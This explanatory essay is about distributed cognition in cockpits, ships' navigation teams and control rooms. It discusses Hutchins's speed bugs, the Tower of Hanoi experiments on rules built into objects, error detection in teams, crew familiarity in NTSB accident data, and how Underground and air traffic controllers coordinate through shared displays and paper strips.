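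A pilot could also memorize the speeds during the quiet period. However, anything the pilot hears or says in the next quarter of an hour could disturb that memory, while a bug set at 152 will stay there.

### Judging distance instead of comparing numbers

Without a salmon bug, a pilot on final approach would have to remember the landing speed, find it on the scale and compare it with the needle every time they glanced at the airspeed dial. With the bug set, the pilot only has to see whether the needle lines up with it. The shorter glance helps because the pilot is also watching the aircraft's descent path and its alignment with the runway.

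Once the pilots have set the black bugs, they likewise no longer need to know that the first one is at 227 knots. The bugs divide the rim of the dial into regions, and pilots learn to see each region as belonging to a flap setting. They still have to remember which setting goes with which bug, because the dial doesn't label them.

At 500 feet above the airport, the pilot monitoring calls out the height, the difference from the target speed and the rate of descent. "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down" means 500 feet up, 4 knots fast and descending at 700 feet per minute. After that, the pilot monitoring speaks up whenever the speed is more than 5 knots from the target, so the pilot flying can follow the speed by listening and keep looking at the runway and the other instruments.

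Hutchins found that the pilot monitoring can check whether the speed is within 5 knots of the target by looking at the salmon bug, without subtracting one number from another. The base of the bug covers about 10 knots of the scale at approach speeds, so a bug set at 128 stretches from roughly 123 to 133. If the needle points at any part of the bug, the speed is within the limit.

The designers did not plan the match between the marker's width and the 5-knot rule. An engineer who helped specify the airspeed indicator on the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the specification gives the width of the marker's tip but not of its base. On the engineering drawings, the base just fits between the large marks, which are 10 knots apart. Engineers drew it that way so that pilots could find the marker easily and it would never hide more than one large mark.

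In a 1999 encyclopaedia entry, *Cognitive Artifacts*, Hutchins lists similar discoveries by people in other jobs. Trainee bartenders, for example, learn to remember an order of several drinks by the shapes of the glasses and where they put them on the bar. Hutchins tried to provide such help deliberately in his own design work. UCSD's *Distributed Cognition in Aviation* describes a graphical control panel for autopilots that he developed with Donald Norman on the principle that important differences in meaning should be easy to see.

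### Whether a speed bug is a memory aid

Hutchins thinks researchers are mistaken when they call the speed bug a memory aid, as they commonly do. Without bugs, pilots would have to remember every speed and the flap setting that goes with it, read the scale and compare the numbers. Bugs let them do a different task, judging distances on a dial, which needs less memory but does not improve it.

Hutchins concludes that calling the bug a memory aid credits the pilot with an improvement that belongs to the whole cockpit system. He writes that speed bugs "do not help pilots remember speeds", but are part of the process by which the cockpit remembers them. In *Cognitive Artifacts* he draws on the psychologists Michael Cole and Peg Griffin to make the same argument about writing. Someone who writes down a fact and reads it later uses the skills of writing and reading to do a job that memory could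 have done, and their memory has not improved.

Someone defending the term "memory aid" could answer that an aid does not have to strengthen anything. A walking stick helps people walk without making their legs stronger, and a memory aid may let people manage with less memory. Hutchins agrees that speed bugs do this, so on this reading the disagreement is mostly about wording.

The defender could also point out that pilots still have to remember what each bug means. If seeing the needle approach the bug at 177 brings "flaps 11" to mind, the bug has worked as a reminder. Hutchins's own first example of a cognitive artifact, a string around a finger, works the same way.

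Hutchins claims that adding bugs does nothing to alter the pilots' memory, but he did not measure it. He notes that reading, speaking and setting the speeds gives pilots many chances to learn them, so the procedure could improve their memory of that day's numbers. Over the years, it could also make them worse at remembering speeds, since he writes in the encyclopaedia entry that skills may atrophy when an artifact takes over the task. Researchers could test the short-term effect in a simulator by covering the bugs halfway through an approach, asking both pilots for the four speeds, and comparing their answers with those of crews who had used only the card.

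Giardino (2025), in another encyclopaedia entry called *Cognitive Artifacts*, contrasts Hutchins's view with the view of philosophers who see such objects as literal extensions of a person's mind. Giardino also points to research on "intention offloading", the use of calendars and phone alerts to remember future tasks. These studies test how well the devices work and how people's opinions of their own memories affect how they use them. The studies come close to testing the factual part of the dispute, although a phone alert interrupts the user and a speed bug does not.

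From the pilot's side, "memory aid" is a reasonable description of the speed bug. Hutchins's argument is stronger as advice about how to explain what crews do. Someone who knew everything about human memory would understand why a cockpit needs cards and bugs, but would still not know how the crew extends the flaps at the right speed. To explain that, a researcher has to include the card, the dial and the calls between the pilots.

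### Moving the rules of a puzzle into its pieces

Hutchins could not take the bugs away from a working crew to see what happened. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, ran a comparable test with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move three objects of different sizes between three places until they reach a given arrangement. They told students to imagine a waitress in an exotic restaurant who must follow three rules:

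1. She may move only one object at a time.
2. She may move an object only to a place where it will be the largest.
3. She may move only the largest object in any place.

Zhang and Norman kept these rules the same and changed the objects. In one version, the students moved oranges between plates and had to memorise all three rules. In another, they moved rings between poles and did not need to learn the third rule, because a ring cannot come off a pole while another is on top of it. In the last version, they moved full cups of coffee, which they could stack. They only had to learn to move one cup at a time, because a small cup on top of a larger one would spill the coffee, and they could not move a cup that had another on top of it.

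Eighteen undergraduates played all three versions in a random order. Before each game they had to recite the stated rules twice without a mistake. *The Interaction of Internal and External Representations in a Problem Solving Task* (Zhang, 1991) gives the averages for what appears to be the same experiment. The shortest solution takes seven moves.

| Version | Rules to memorise | Time | Moves | Errors per game |
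|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges | 3 | 131.0 seconds | 19.7 | 1.4 |
| Donuts | 2 | 83.0 seconds | 14.0 | 0.61 |
| Coffee | 1 | 53.9 seconds | 11.4 | 0.22 |

The students took less than half as long with coffee as with oranges, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). The difference between donuts and coffee was not significant (p > 0.3), so the experiment supports the contrast between the extremes better than it supports a steady gain with each rule the objects enforce. Nobody broke a rule that the objects enforced, but such rules are hard to break, and the coffee version left only one other rule to get wrong.

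Zhang and Norman suggest that students who could check a rule by looking had more working memory left for planning. They also note that the spilling rule may have hinted at a good strategy, which is to move the smallest cup to its final place first. Students did this in 16 of the 18 coffee games, but in only 11 of the orange games and 10 of the donut games. If the rule did help this way, some of the improvement came from the hint and not from having less to remember.

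After the games, few students could state the rules that the objects had enforced. This supports Hutchins's view, because the cups could not have reminded students of rules they had never learned. Yet Zhang and Norman also accept the idea of a memory aid, since the students could look at a picture of the final arrangement and did not have to remember it. Norman's earlier distinction between two points of view helps reconcile these findings. For the person and the objects together, the coffee version is an easier way to do the same task, while for the person alone it is a different task.

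In two further experiments, with 24 students each, Zhang and Norman varied the number of rules from one to four. The fourth rule was that the smallest and largest objects could not share a place unless the middle one was there too. Zhang reports the time taken for each move in the shortest possible solution:

| Number of rules | All rules memorised | All but one built into the objects |
|---|---|---|
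| 1 | 2.3 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 2 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 18.5 | 12.5 |

With three rules, the students who had to memorise them took more than twice as long as those who did not. Adding a fourth memorised rule did not make the puzzle harder, and Zhang and Norman think this is because it also reduced the number of possible moves. Students with too much to remember could just make whatever moves the rules allowed.

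In another experiment, Zhang and Norman gave 36 students versions of the puzzle that used size, colour or position to show the order of the objects and their current state. The students had to memorise all the rules. They could see an order of sizes but had to learn an order of colours, such as red before green before yellow, yet they were not significantly faster with sizes than with colours. This suggests that information may not always be easier to use when it is outside the head, though Zhang and Norman suspect that an order of three colours was too easy to learn to make a difference. Students were faster and made fewer errors with position than with either size or colour. This result is relevant to the airspeed dial because the bugs show speeds as positions.

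These puzzles are limited evidence about pilots. The students were beginners who played each version once, whereas pilots use the bugs on every flight. Unlike a cup, which physically prevents a bad move, a bug cannot stop an aircraft from slowing below 128 knots. The experiments were also not fully independent of Hutchins's work, since they came from the same San Diego laboratory and shared a NASA grant with the cockpit study.

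Zhang, Johnson and colleagues (1997), in *Direct Interaction Representation of Cockpit Information Displays*, applied the idea to real instruments. They ranked five systems for finding an aircraft's position by how much of the necessary information was on the display and how much the pilot had to supply. They predicted that displays with more of the information would be more efficient, and had begun experiments to measure how people performed with them.

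## Overlapping knowledge and the correction of errors

Speed bugs and speed cards make some mistakes rarer, but people still misread scales and mishear numbers. Seifert and Hutchins studied what happens to such mistakes in navigation teams at sea. Every team they observed worked satisfactorily, and the finished positions suggested few errors, but the researchers' notes and recordings of the work revealed surprisingly many. The teams detected and corrected nearly all of them without outside help.

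*Learning from Error* gives no counts, so readers cannot calculate a rate of correction from it. It would also omit any error that both the team and the researchers missed. The researchers were well placed to notice errors, though, because they had recordings to review and Hutchins had navigated at sea for many years.

Seifert and Hutchins add on-the-job training to the usual explanations for error, which are tiredness, confusion and inattention. Experienced sailors leave a navigation team and beginners join, so the team has to train new members while it finds the ship's position. A school can teach a beginner to use a sight, but the beginner can generally learn to work with the others only by doing it. The team will therefore make mistakes during this training even if every sailor is alert.

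### Four conditions for catching an error

Seifert and Hutchins list four things a person needs to detect an error, whether their own or someone else's. The examples here use the harbour approach from the fix cycle.

| Condition | What it requires | Example on the bridge | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Seeing or hearing the error, or some sign of it | The plotter hears the recorder repeat each bearing | A bearing taker out on the wing cannot see the chart |
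| Knowledge or expectation | Knowing how the work is done, or roughly what the result should be | The plotter has projected that the lighthouse should next bear 146 | A newcomer has no idea which bearings to expect |
| Attention | Monitoring the work and comparing it with the expectation | A recorder with a spare moment listens to the plotter | Everyone is busy with their own job |
| Perspective | Looking at the aspect of the work that is wrong | The plotter treats 135 as a direction | A bearing taker treats 135 as three digits |

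Hutchins uses the term "horizon of observation" for the part of the team's work that a member can see or hear. On the *Palau*, a shared telephone circuit and an open chart table widened this horizon. Many of the corrections came from people watching those around them, and each member seemed to take responsibility for any part of the work he could contribute to. In the 1990 chapter that AcaWiki summarises, Hutchins writes that the real division of labour looked very little like the official one, because people often helped with each other's tasks.

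The bridge's layout also lets senior sailors step in. According to the University of St Andrews, the quartermaster of the watch, who marks the ship's position on the chart, works close enough to the others to oversee them, help them or take over. Nobody writes down who did what, so when a senior sailor takes over a junior's task, only the people present know about it. An investigator with only the log and the chart would learn little about how the team caught its errors.

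People with a wide horizon of observation are also easier to distract, because they can hear everything. A heavy workload puts people under stress, so they make more errors and have less attention left to notice other people's.

### What the third line of position adds

To see how well the third line works as a check, suppose three landmarks lie 4,000 yards from the ship and bear 034, 094 and 154. A bearing taker reads the second from the wrong ten-degree mark and reports 104. The plotter then draws a line through the correct landmark at the wrong angle, and the line misses the ship's true position by the distance to the landmark times the sine of the error:

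- For an error of 1 degree, 4,000 × sin 1° = 70 yards.
- For an error of 10 degrees, 4,000 × sin 10° = 695 yards.

If the team used only the first two landmarks, the lines would cross about 740 yards from the ship's true position, and nothing on the chart would look wrong. With all three, the lines form a triangle with sides of roughly 740 to 910 yards. Each side is 3 to 4 centimetres long on a 1:20,000 harbour chart, so the plotter is very likely to notice the triangle.

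A 1-degree error produces a much smaller triangle, with sides of about 80 yards, or less than 4 millimetres on the same chart. The plotter cannot distinguish this from the effect of ordinary rounding, which alone can produce sides of up to 120 yards with these landmarks. The third line therefore reveals gross misreadings but not small ones, which suits the job because small errors matter least.

A large triangle reveals an error but not which line contains it, since the ship might be at any of the three corners. The plotter can find the wrong line by comparing the corners with the position projected from the last fix. In this example, one corner is the ship's true position and should lie near the projected one, while the other two are at least 740 yards away. The line that does not pass through the true corner was drawn from the misread bearing. This reasoning fails if the ship has turned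 since the last fix and nobody has told the plotter. A third line also does not help with an error common to all three bearings. If the bearing takers all read their sights equally late, the lines still meet, but further along the track.

### Careers that follow the path of the data

After the crew finds the faulty line, someone also has to work out how the mistake happened. The Navy's way of promoting navigators makes this easier. Novices begin with the simplest jobs, such as reading bearings, and move on to jobs that process what others have read, so their careers follow the same path as the data. A plotter who receives a wrong bearing has therefore already worked as a bearing taker and made similar errors.

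Seifert and Hutchins point out that cooperative work need not be arranged this way, and that apparently nobody intended it here. The arrangement helps because the people in a position to see an error usually know the operations that could have caused it. Hutchins claimed in the 1990 chapter that this overlapping knowledge makes the system "very robust in the face of individual component failure". The drawback is that the Navy has to teach several people the same skills, though only one person uses them at a time.

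One of their examples shows how a more experienced navigator can use an error to find out what a novice already understands. At noon, with the ship directly west of a harbour entrance, someone asked a novice how far west it should go to be back by 1600. The novice measured the distance the ship could travel in an hour and marked four such lengths west from the entrance. An experienced quartermaster who was watching objected that if the ship kept going west to that mark, it would not be back by 1600.

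In an invented example, the ship makes 10 knots and is 10 nautical miles out at noon. The novice's mark is 40 miles out, so the ship would reach it at 1500 and get home at 1900. The correct method first sets aside the hour needed to return from the noon position, which leaves three hours. The ship can spend half of that time going further west, so it should turn round at 1330, 25 miles out.

The novice had correctly answered a more familiar question, which is how far away a ship can be and still get home in four hours. He could already measure distance with dividers and relate it to time, and lacked only a way to allow for the outward trip. An instructor who recognises this can explain only that step.

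In practice, corrections are often less helpful. Seifert and Hutchins heard some that amounted to a complaint or an exhortation to do better, and they note that this may be all a corrector can manage while doing their own job. An apprenticeship, in which two people do one person's task, leaves more time for teaching but requires an extra crew member. Everyone within earshot also hears corrections made aloud, so novices can learn from other people's mistakes and more senior sailors can learn how to correct someone well.

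### Bearing takers as meter readers

Bearing takers know that their digits stand for directions, but they often work as what Seifert and Hutchins call "meter readers" and so miss errors they could catch. Suppose a sailor on the right-hand side of a ship heading north reads 135 and reports 235. Every landmark visible on that side bears between 000 and 180, so a sailor who pictured 235 as a direction would realise that it points to the other side of the ship. A sailor who thinks only of the digits has no reason to doubt the number and passes the error on to the plotter.

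The gyrocompass display shows the bearing taker only part of the scale. Seifert and Hutchins suggest a small change, adding an indication of all 360 degrees as a reminder of where each number lies on the circle.

Seifert and Hutchins also see a risk in overlapping knowledge, because someone who knows which bearing is plausible may be more likely to see it. If the plotter and the bearing taker both expect 146, the bearing taker could glance at a hairline near 144 and report 146. The report would then match the plotter's projection, but the match would be weak evidence that the bearing was correct. A bearing taker with no expectations makes more of the mistakes that an expectation could have prevented, but the report is independent of what the plotter believes. Seifert and Hutchins leave the choice to the designer, based on the conditions and goals of the particular system.

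### The evaluator

Some ships assign a qualified navigator to watch the team and do none of its computations. This evaluator checks how the others work and whether the resulting position makes sense given what is visible outside. He is unusually well placed to catch errors because he has the necessary knowledge and no task competing for his attention. Seifert and Hutchins compare the role with that of a ship's captain or the senior captain in an airliner, who also monitor the work more than they do it.

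This arrangement has two drawbacks. An evaluator who judges the product often finds an error much later than someone checking during the computation would. The team also loses the labour of one of its most capable members, which Seifert and Hutchins describe in their 1989 conference version as "wasting" a knowledgeable participant. If the evaluator took over some of the plotting, the team might make fewer errors but would probably catch a smaller share of them.

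To see when the exchange is worthwhile, suppose a team without an evaluator makes 20 errors in an hour and misses 10% of them, so 2 get through. A team with an evaluator might make 30 errors because it has one fewer skilled person doing the work, but if it misses only 5%, 1.5 get through. If it missed 7%, 2.1 would get through and the advantage would disappear. Nobody has measured these rates on a real bridge, and Seifert and Hutchins say they know of no way to quantify the trade-offs they describe.

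### Crews who have flown together

Sailors on the same ship can learn each other's jobs and habits over months, but airline pilots usually have less time. Most airline and military transport crews fly together briefly and then disband, whereas some military units keep the same people together indefinitely (Barker, Clothier and colleagues, 1996, *Crew resource management*). If shared experience helps a crew catch errors, crews should do worse when they have just met.

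Some of the best-known evidence on this came from *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3* (Foushee, Lauber and colleagues, 1986), a NASA study designed to measure how tiredness affects airline pilots. Twenty volunteer crews of twin-engine jets each flew a realistic trip in a simulator, with routine work followed by an unexpected mechanical problem that sharply increased the workload. Half the crews flew the simulator within two to three hours of finishing a busy three-day schedule of short flights, and the other half flew it after at least three days off duty.

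The crews who had just come off duty were significantly more tired than the rested crews, but they communicated significantly more, and an expert observer rated their performance generally better on several measures relevant to safety. According to an account of the study quoted on the blog Isegoria, the researchers' explanation was that most of the tired crews had just spent three days working as a team, while most of the rested crews had no recent experience together. When the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that having recently flown together mattered far more than fatigue.

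This is suggestive, but the experiment did not vary familiarity. Pilots who had just flown for three days were also in better practice, regardless of partner, and 20 crews are too few to separate the two effects with any confidence. The researchers also arrived at the familiarity explanation after seeing an unexpected result. A cleaner test would take pilots straight from three days of flying and assign half of them at random to new partners.

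The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, looked for the same pattern in real accidents. Its *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examines 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the Board had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. To judge whether new pairings were unusually common among them, the NTSB asked four airlines how long crews stayed together in one month of 1993. If a pairing lasts *n* flights on average, about 1 in *n* flights is a crew's first together, and the same calculation works for days.

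| Flights | Crew's first flight together | Crew's first day together |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with known pairings | 44% (7 of 16) | 73% (11 of 15) |
| Major airline 1 | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Major airline 2 | 3.9% | Not available |
| Small passenger airline | 10.5% | 30.3% |
| Small cargo airline | 7.1% | Not available |

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even at the small passenger airline's rates, the highest in the table, accident counts this high would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples of the same size. But the NTSB knew the pairing history in fewer than half of the accidents. If investigators were more likely to record it when a crew had just met, the percentages would be too high. In the worst case, where none of the 22 crews with unknown histories was on its first day, the first-day share would fall from 73% to 30%, about the same as the small passenger airline's. The first-flight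 share would fall to 19%, still well above every airline in the table.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The four airlines' figures come from 1993, after all the accidents, and the estimate assumes that new pairings are spread randomly over time. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in that position, and such pilots may also change captains more often, so some of the apparent effect of unfamiliarity could be due to inexperience. The NTSB checked whether the pattern arose because many captains choose to fly the first leg with a new first officer. This did not appear to explain it, because 7 of the 12 captain-flown accident flights with known pairings were not the crew's first together. In a letter about the study, the NTSB acknowledged the "inherent limitations of accident data" and called the associations potentially interesting.

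The NTSB identified 302 errors in the 37 events, of which 70 were failures by one crew member to monitor or challenge another's mistake. These failures occurred in 31 of the events. In the most common kind, the captain did not change the plan when the situation required it, and the first officer did not speak up. These figures do not show how often monitoring fails on ordinary flights, because a flight on which the first officer spoke up in time would rarely become an accident. Seifert and Hutchins had the opposite problem, because they observed only teams that were coping.

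The captain was the pilot flying in 30 of the 37 accidents. Captains and first officers usually take turns, so about half would be normal. The NTSB therefore set aside 22 cases in which circumstances such as bad weather might have put the captain at the controls. In the remaining 15, the captain was flying in 13. This fits Seifert and Hutchins's account of careers on a ship, where data passes from junior to senior sailors, so the checker has usually done the job being checked. When a captain flies, the checker is the junior pilot, who has never been a captain at that airline and may hesitate to correct one. When the first officer flies, the more experienced pilot does the checking. Lack of experience and reluctance to challenge a superior may both have contributed to the accidents, and the figures cannot separate their effects.

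### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. This would reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights, but it would also remove the second observer for 120 to 150 minutes at a time. Current European guidance limits a pilot's nap at the controls to 45 minutes.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assessed the proposal for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, using a large survey of pilots, interviews with industry and two simulator experiments. In one experiment, a pilot flying alone during a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong airport for a diversion. Nobody corrected the choice until the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together with a standard checklist of facts, options and risks. This is a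 single case, and the pilot might have found the mistake by working through the same checklist alone. Almost all the participants in that experiment were concerned about the loss of monitoring and cross-checking.

A sleeping pilot still knows how to do the job but does not know what is happening on the flight. Waking the pilot does not restore the crew at once, because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes and the pilot has to catch up on the flight. Crews in the other experiment reported difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest. The pilot left alone may also be poor at catching their own errors, since 80% of the crews in that experiment reported high fatigue during the solo period and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

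In one result that looks more favourable to the proposal, crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a period of solo flying. However, the fire started after the second pilot had woken and returned to the cockpit, so the experiment tested a crew with a recently woken member, not a pilot alone. Rutten and colleagues also caution that it had few participants.

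The second pilot also notices when the first becomes unwell. In a 1971 study cited by Rutten and colleagues, researchers simulated subtle incapacitation in a pilot, and detection took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, with an average of about a minute and a half. A flight attendant could visit the cockpit every 15 minutes as a substitute for the second pilot, but if a pilot fell ill at a random moment, the next visit would come seven and a half minutes later on average. The attendant might also miss subtle signs, such as slightly incoherent behaviour, that another pilot would recognise.

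The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded that with current cockpits an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". It listed cross-checks among the main areas of concern, along with fatigue, grogginess after sleep, physiological needs and the detection of incapacitation. This does not show that solo cruise flight is more dangerous, partly because manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to compensate for the missing pilot. EASA plans to evaluate new monitoring technology in cockpits that still have two pilots, and says any later move to smaller crews will depend on the safety data from those flights.

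## How cockpit crews and control rooms keep each other informed

Crews who work side by side seldom need a briefing. Each person has a separate job but learns much of what the others know from shared displays, from watching colleagues work, or from overhearing their conversations. A pilot who has slept through part of a flight, however, has to catch up on what the other pilot knows.

### A clearance to climb

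In *Distributed cognition in an airline cockpit* (1996), Hutchins and Tove Klausen followed one message through a cockpit, using a recording of an airline crew in a flight simulator. The aircraft had a crew of three, as many airliners then did. The captain flew, the first officer handled the radio, and the second officer looked after the engines and other systems.

During the climb, the first officer asked the air traffic controller for a higher altitude, and the controller replied with a new radio frequency. The crew understood the reply because they knew that each controller is responsible for one block of airspace and cannot approve altitudes above it, so they expected the controller of the next block to decide. Someone without this knowledge might think the controller had ignored the request. The first officer changed frequency and asked again, and the new controller cleared the aircraft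 to 33,000 feet and asked the crew to expedite the climb.

The cleared altitude then existed in several forms, and different people could see or hear each one:

| Form | Who could see or hear it | What it let them check |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's voice on the radio | Everyone listening to that frequency | Whether the answer matched the request |
| The first officer's repetition of the clearance | The controller and the rest of the crew | Whether the first officer had heard correctly |
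| The number in the altitude alerter, a device that warns the crew as the aircraft nears the altitude they have set | Both pilots, and the second officer behind them | Whether the number matched what each had heard |
| The altimeters | The same three people | Whether the aircraft was levelling off in the right place |

The captain could learn the altitude either by hearing it or by seeing the first officer set it, and so needed no separate report.

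One of the pilots missed the end of the controller's message and said so, and a colleague supplied the missing words about expediting the climb. He could tell that he had missed something because a clearance has a standard form. It names the flight, gives the instruction and states the altitude, so any words after the altitude must be an addition. He also knew that his colleagues had been listening to the same frequency, so he could ask them instead of making other pilots wait while the controller repeated the message.

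Hutchins and Klausen explain the repair by the crew's access to the same information, combined with each member's expectations about what the others had heard. In the terms of the ship studies, the three crew members' horizons of observation overlapped, and the overlap was useful because they all knew about it.

Shared expectations can also hide an error, as a bearing taker's expectation of a particular number can. Suppose the controller had cleared the aircraft to 31,000 feet. All three crew members were waiting to hear 33,000 and might have heard that instead, and the number in the alerter would have matched what each of them remembered. The best remaining check is for the first officer to repeat the altitude to the controller, who knows which one he meant to give.

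The analysis covers a short stretch of one simulated flight, so it cannot show how often crews leave such gaps open.

### A disrupted service on the London Underground

In the simulator, the whole crew could listen to the same radio frequency, but staff in a railway control room make separate telephone calls, so a nearby colleague usually hears only one side of each. In *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, Heath and Luff (1991) examined how two people in London Underground control rooms coordinate their work despite this.

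According to AcaWiki's summary of *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, Heath and Luff concentrated on the Bakerloo Line, using audio and video recordings, observation and interviews. The line controller manages the train service and telephones drivers and station managers. The divisional information assistant makes announcements to passengers over the public address system. They sit side by side at one desk, with closed-circuit monitors that show the station platforms. They both face the fixed line diagram, a long strip of lights that shows where the trains are. Everyone also uses a paper timetable, which defines good service.

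The controller's main job is to manage the gaps between trains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trains should run four minutes apart and a passenger's illness delays one by six minutes, so the gap in front of it grows to ten. The controller can ask the driver of the train just ahead to wait four minutes, and the driver of the one before that to wait two. The three gaps are then six minutes each, instead of four, four and ten. The longest wait falls from ten minutes to six, and the average wait for passengers who arrive at random falls from about 3.7 minutes to 3. However, passengers on two working trains are now held at platforms, and somebody should tell them why.

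The information assistant usually makes announcements without being told to by the controller. Heath and Luff recorded several cases in which the assistant overheard the controller's call to a driver and began the announcement before the call had ended. They call this monitoring surreptitious because the assistant was doing other work and did not appear to be listening. It lets the two cooperate closely without disturbing each other.

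The controller also helps the assistant to overhear. Martin's *Control Rooms*, a handbook entry that compares several such studies, reports that controllers worded their calls so that the assistant could follow them, and that they also looked pointedly at the line diagram or exaggerated an action. Heath and Luff draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who distinguished the person a speaker is addressing from others within earshot. The controller addresses the driver on the telephone but chooses some of the words for the assistant.

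After a serious disruption, the controller has to rework the timetable, for example by letting late trains take each other's places, and he marks the temporary changes on the paper copy. A colleague at the next seat cannot easily read these marks as he makes them. The controller sometimes mutters the train numbers while he works, without addressing anyone, which lets the assistant follow his reasoning and prepare for the new service.

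An assistant can also use glances to correct a controller without taking over the controller's job. In one recorded case, the controller was on the telephone and paying no attention to a crisis on the line, so the assistant tried to alert him by looking rapidly back and forth between the line diagram and a monitor. Speaking would have interrupted the call and implied that the controller was failing at his job. A glance is easier to miss, but the controller can act on it without anyone mentioning the lapse.

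The diagram and the cameras show the assistant which trains have stopped, but Heath and Luff argue that these displays are not enough to make sense of a colleague's cues. Staff also have to know the day's earlier problems and changes, which AcaWiki calls the "natural history of the day". The timing of the announcements supports Heath and Luff's argument, because the assistant can hear a decision to hold a train during the telephone call, before the diagram shows that the train has failed to leave. An assistant who relied on the diagram would also have to guess whether the controller had held the train on purpose.

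The recordings are good evidence that staff coordinate in this way, since anyone can replay them and compare the timing of a call with the timing of an announcement. They are weaker evidence about intentions. An assistant who glances repeatedly between two displays may be checking them for himself or trying to draw his colleague's attention to them, and an analyst can judge only from the situation and what the colleague does next. Heath and Luff also did not measure how much later the announcements would come, or how many more would be wrong, if the two people sat in different rooms.

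They took the findings as a warning for designers. If everyone had an individual display, staff could no longer learn anything from a colleague's glance at the diagram, because they couldn't see what the colleague was looking at. They proposed an electronic timetable that staff would write on with a pen, as they did on paper, and that would send each change to everyone at once. *Collaboration and control* (1992), a journal article on the same control rooms, links the failure of some new technology to its designers' neglect of ordinary working practice. This neglect is easy in control rooms because, as Heath and Luff (2000) note in *Team work*, their organisations allocate tasks clearly and specify procedures in detail, so a designer could mistake the specification for a description of the work.

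### What a neighbour can read from a paper strip

Air traffic controllers used paper strips to coordinate for decades, and many still do. A printer produces a strip for each flight shortly before the aircraft enters a controller's sector, the block of airspace that the controller manages. The strip is about 13.5 centimetres long and 2.5 high and sits in a holder on a board below the radar screen. The radar shows the aircraft's current position, while the strip lists its planned route and altitude. The controller writes each change on the strip by hand.

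*Is Paper Safer?* (Mackay, 1999) describes four months spent with one team of controllers at Athis Mons, a centre near Paris that handled traffic over about a fifth of France. Mackay and her colleagues took detailed notes on more than 100 hours of work and filmed nearly half of it. They also compared the centre with seven other control rooms in France and the Netherlands. Two or three controllers usually worked together. The radar controller talked to the pilots of up to 20 aircraft, while the planning controller received new flights and telephoned neighbouring sectors.

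One of her examples is a strip for an Air France flight from Bordeaux to Paris Orly, which started at 31,000 feet. A colleague who glanced at strips like this one could learn several things without asking:

| Mark or position | What a colleague can tell from it |
|---|---|
| A circle around Orly's code | The flight will go next to the controllers who guide aircraft into Orly |
| An underlined 250 with an arrow pointing down | The pilot has agreed to descend to 25,000 feet |
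| A V over the last of four beacons on the route | The pilot may fly there directly and skip the two beacons in between |
| A strip pushed to the left or right in its holder | The flight has a problem, or the controller has something still to do about it |
| Two strips side by side | The two aircraft may come too close to each other |

Controllers write differently from one another, so colleagues can also tell who made a mark. Martin reports that sociologists from Lancaster University, who studied British air traffic control from the late 1980s, found that colleagues could see from a strip how a flight had changed and who had decided on the change. The sociologists also saw controllers "cock out" a problem strip, tilting it out of line so that anyone looking at the board would notice it. Jégoux, Mieusset and Follet (2018), a former controller and two serving ones, describe a control tower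 where the order of the strips helps the controller picture the traffic and detect conflicts.

Controllers also communicate by how they handle the strips. When a new flight arrives, the planning controller at Athis Mons judges how soon the radar controller needs to know. If the flight can wait, the planner keeps the strip on their own side, outside the radar controller's field of view. If it will need attention soon, the planner moves the strip to the edge of that field. For an urgent problem, the planner signals the urgency by leaning into the radar controller's space and laying the strip on top of their board. The radar controller can still wait for a suitable pause before dealing with the strip.

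Handling the strips also shows who is responsible for an aircraft. When traffic grows and the team divides a group of sectors between two desks, controllers carry the strips across, and everyone recognises whoever picks up a strip as now in charge of that flight. In control towers, which manage take-offs and movement on the ground, controllers pass the strip from desk to desk and sometimes throw it.

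Paper flight strips can get lost. Mackay heard of a student who put a strip in his pocket while busy and then could not find it, and of a thrown strip that fell to the floor without the receiving controller noticing. The aircraft still appeared on radar in such cases, so the team had another way to discover the loss.

### What each mechanism costs in attention

People can look at a shared display when they choose, without interrupting anyone, so it suits information that several people need at different times. But controllers are already busy watching the radar, and anyone who doesn't look at the display will miss what it shows. A person who changes a display also cannot be sure that a colleague has noticed. This was less of a problem on the Underground, where the line diagram was placed so that each person could see the other looking at it.

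Acting visibly takes very little extra effort, since a controller has to place the flight strip somewhere anyway. The watcher has to know the job well enough to interpret the movement, and has to be nearby and looking the right way when it happens, because a movement leaves no record unless it also changes something, like the position of a strip. Some equipment, such as airliner side-sticks that hide one pilot's inputs from the other, removes this source of information. Exaggerating a movement for a colleague's benefit takes effort and demands the colleague's attention, like any other message.

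A radar controller can follow a planner's telephone call without looking up, just as pilots can hear speeds called out while their eyes are on something else. Mackay found that planning controllers deliberately spoke to both the person on the line and the colleague beside them. However, it is difficult to follow two conversations at once. If 20 aircraft each need one ten-second exchange with the radar controller, there are 200 seconds in which the controller can hardly take in a neighbour's call. More talk can even make a group's judgement worse.

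Listening takes less effort with practice. Controllers at Athis Mons who were chatting with the researchers would stop in mid-sentence, deal with a problem at a nearby desk, and return as much as half an hour later to finish the sentence. A senior controller said they did this deliberately to practise keeping track of the traffic while doing something else. An American pilot who visited the room saw only people relaxing. Students have to learn this skill, so a room with many beginners will probably coordinate less by ear than its layout suggests.

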